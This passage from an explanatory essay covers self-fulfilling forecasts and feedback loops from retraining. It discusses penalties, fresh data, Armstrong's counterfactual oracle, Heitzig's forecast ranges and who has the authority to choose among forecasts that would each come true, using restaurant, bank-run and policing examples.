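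A penalty can stop the final forecast from depending on where retraining starts, but only by making that forecast inaccurate. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that stronger regularization may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the restaurant example, once δ exceeds about 0.234, the penalty toward 0 leaves no stable point at which most restaurants survive.

Fresh data that the forecasts have not affected have a milder effect. Suppose that a share m of the training data comes from hidden restaurants, of which 55 per cent survive. Full retraining then follows the update

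p → 0.55m + (1 − m) f(p).

If m is above about 0.29, the forecast can no longer settle at a low value, and every starting point leads to a high one. But with m = 0.3, the forecast settles at about 0.825, while 94 per cent of restaurants with visible forecasts survive and 55 per cent of those with hidden forecasts do. The forecast is therefore wrong for both groups, and 30 per cent of restaurants lose the benefit of a visible forecast. If conditions were worse and fewer than half of restaurants survived unaided, hiding the same share of forecasts would pull the forecast down instead of up.

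In the restaurant model, unlike the petrol example, slower schedules do not move the dividing point, but they give people time to react. Starting from 0.40, the forecast is still at 0.354 after four rounds with η = 0.2, compared with 0.080 under full retraining. A developer who watches for a growing gap between forecasts and outcomes then has a much better chance of stepping in.

Even a small change to a model's parameters could cause a large change in outcomes if people react strongly to it. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post by a contributor named Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes people who supervise a model and decide when to follow it. If an update makes the model more accurate but changes its predictions in ways they did not expect, they may stop trusting it and make every decision themselves.

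### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* breaks the loop by learning only from cases in which nobody read the forecast. In one version, the system makes a forecast every round, but in a random tenth of rounds the operators erase it before anyone sees it, and they train the system only on those rounds. The system therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and it gains nothing by influencing its readers. In Armstrong's simulation, this forecaster soon settled on the value that occurred without a forecast. A second forecaster, which averaged all past outcomes as if its forecasts had no influence, ended either at a self-fulfilling forecast with a large error or stuck at the lower limit of its range.

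In the restaurant example, the counterfactual forecast is 55 per cent, whatever the starting model, but when lenders read it, about 65 per cent of restaurants survive. Heitzig objects to the method because it assumes that people never learn the answer. Once they have read it, that assumption is false, and the answer describes a situation that isn't the real one. A lender who wants to know how healthy a business is by itself may still prefer the counterfactual answer, but a town planning its tax revenue needs to know how many restaurants will actually survive.

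The method can also fail when there are other forecasters. In the example of the two newspapers, the logit of a bank run's probability is 0.2 + 0.75h₁ + 0.75h₂. If each paper trains only on rounds in which it withheld its own forecast, and the two never withhold in the same round, each learns only from rounds in which the other published. Both then settle on 69 per cent, although a run would have a probability of 55 per cent if neither published. With a third paper of equal influence, the feedback in each paper's withheld rounds rises to 1.5, and the outcome again depends on the starting forecasts. To avoid these failures, the papers would have to withhold their forecasts in the same rounds.

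Heitzig proposes that the system report a range, which would still influence the outcome but leave the system no choice of forecast. A reader may narrow the range and act on the narrower version, so he requires the range to contain every outcome this could cause and nothing else. Several ranges can meet this requirement, and the system reports the smallest. For a single probability, the smallest range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that retraining would reach from there. This holds if the response curve is continuous and never falls, and if the reaction to a range never lies outside the reactions to the individual values in it. For the restaurants, the range is 55 to 98.3 per cent.

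This leaves out the low forecast, which would also come true. Heitzig offers an even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but the resulting range, here 2.7 to 98.3 per cent, is almost useless to a lender. He calls the choice between the versions a real modelling decision, so the developer still has discretion even though the system no longer does. The simple form can also fail to produce a single range. In his example of a start-up founder who is unsettled by ambiguity, the smallest answer consists of every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered single values above that, unless the answer is required to be an unbroken interval. Finally, the method requires knowing how people would react to ranges the system has never announced, and records of past forecasts don't contain that information.

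### Who may decide

Once a developer knows that forecasts of 2.7 and 98.3 per cent would both come true, keeping the default starting model is also a decision, and the restaurant owners can reasonably ask the developer to justify it. King and Mertens quote Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue similarly that a credit score becomes a normative matter "requiring moral justification and rationale" if it helps to create the distress it is meant to predict.

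King and Mertens argue that people can bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy on purpose only if others remain confused or unaware. If everyone knows that an announcement is meant to make itself true, it is a step toward shaping the future and no longer a genuine prediction. That seems right about the word "prediction", but a forecast can still come true when its purpose is known. Suppose the developer tells lenders that either forecast would be accurate if published, and that it picked the higher one to keep restaurants open. Each lender still has a reason to lend if it expects the others to lend. The developer could therefore publish the alternatives, its choice and the reasons for it, as a public body would when it sets a policy.

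A self-fulfilling prediction can be impossible to check even when everyone is open about it. In another of King and Mertens' examples, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support in light of the patient's interests. Everyone involved understands that the decision will make the prediction true, and nobody wants the patient to die. But after the patient dies, nobody can tell whether the outcome would also have been poor with continued treatment.

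Heitzig describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for cases where an AI system has several consistent forecasts to choose from. Under the proposal, the choice should follow criteria that people have written down in advance and opened to audit, such as a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, and should not be made by the part of the system that predicts. This makes the choice visible, but someone must still decide what counts as harm and whose harm to consider.

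Steering away from a bank run may be fairly uncontroversial, since nearly everyone is better off without one and a financial regulator already has the authority to act. Police patrols are harder because, if two areas have equal crime rates, the records of discovered crime can confirm any division of the patrols. The residents of the two areas may want different divisions, and better forecasting cannot settle their disagreement. A software company has no obvious right to settle it for them, either deliberately or through its default settings. That decision belongs to a body that answers to the residents of both areas.
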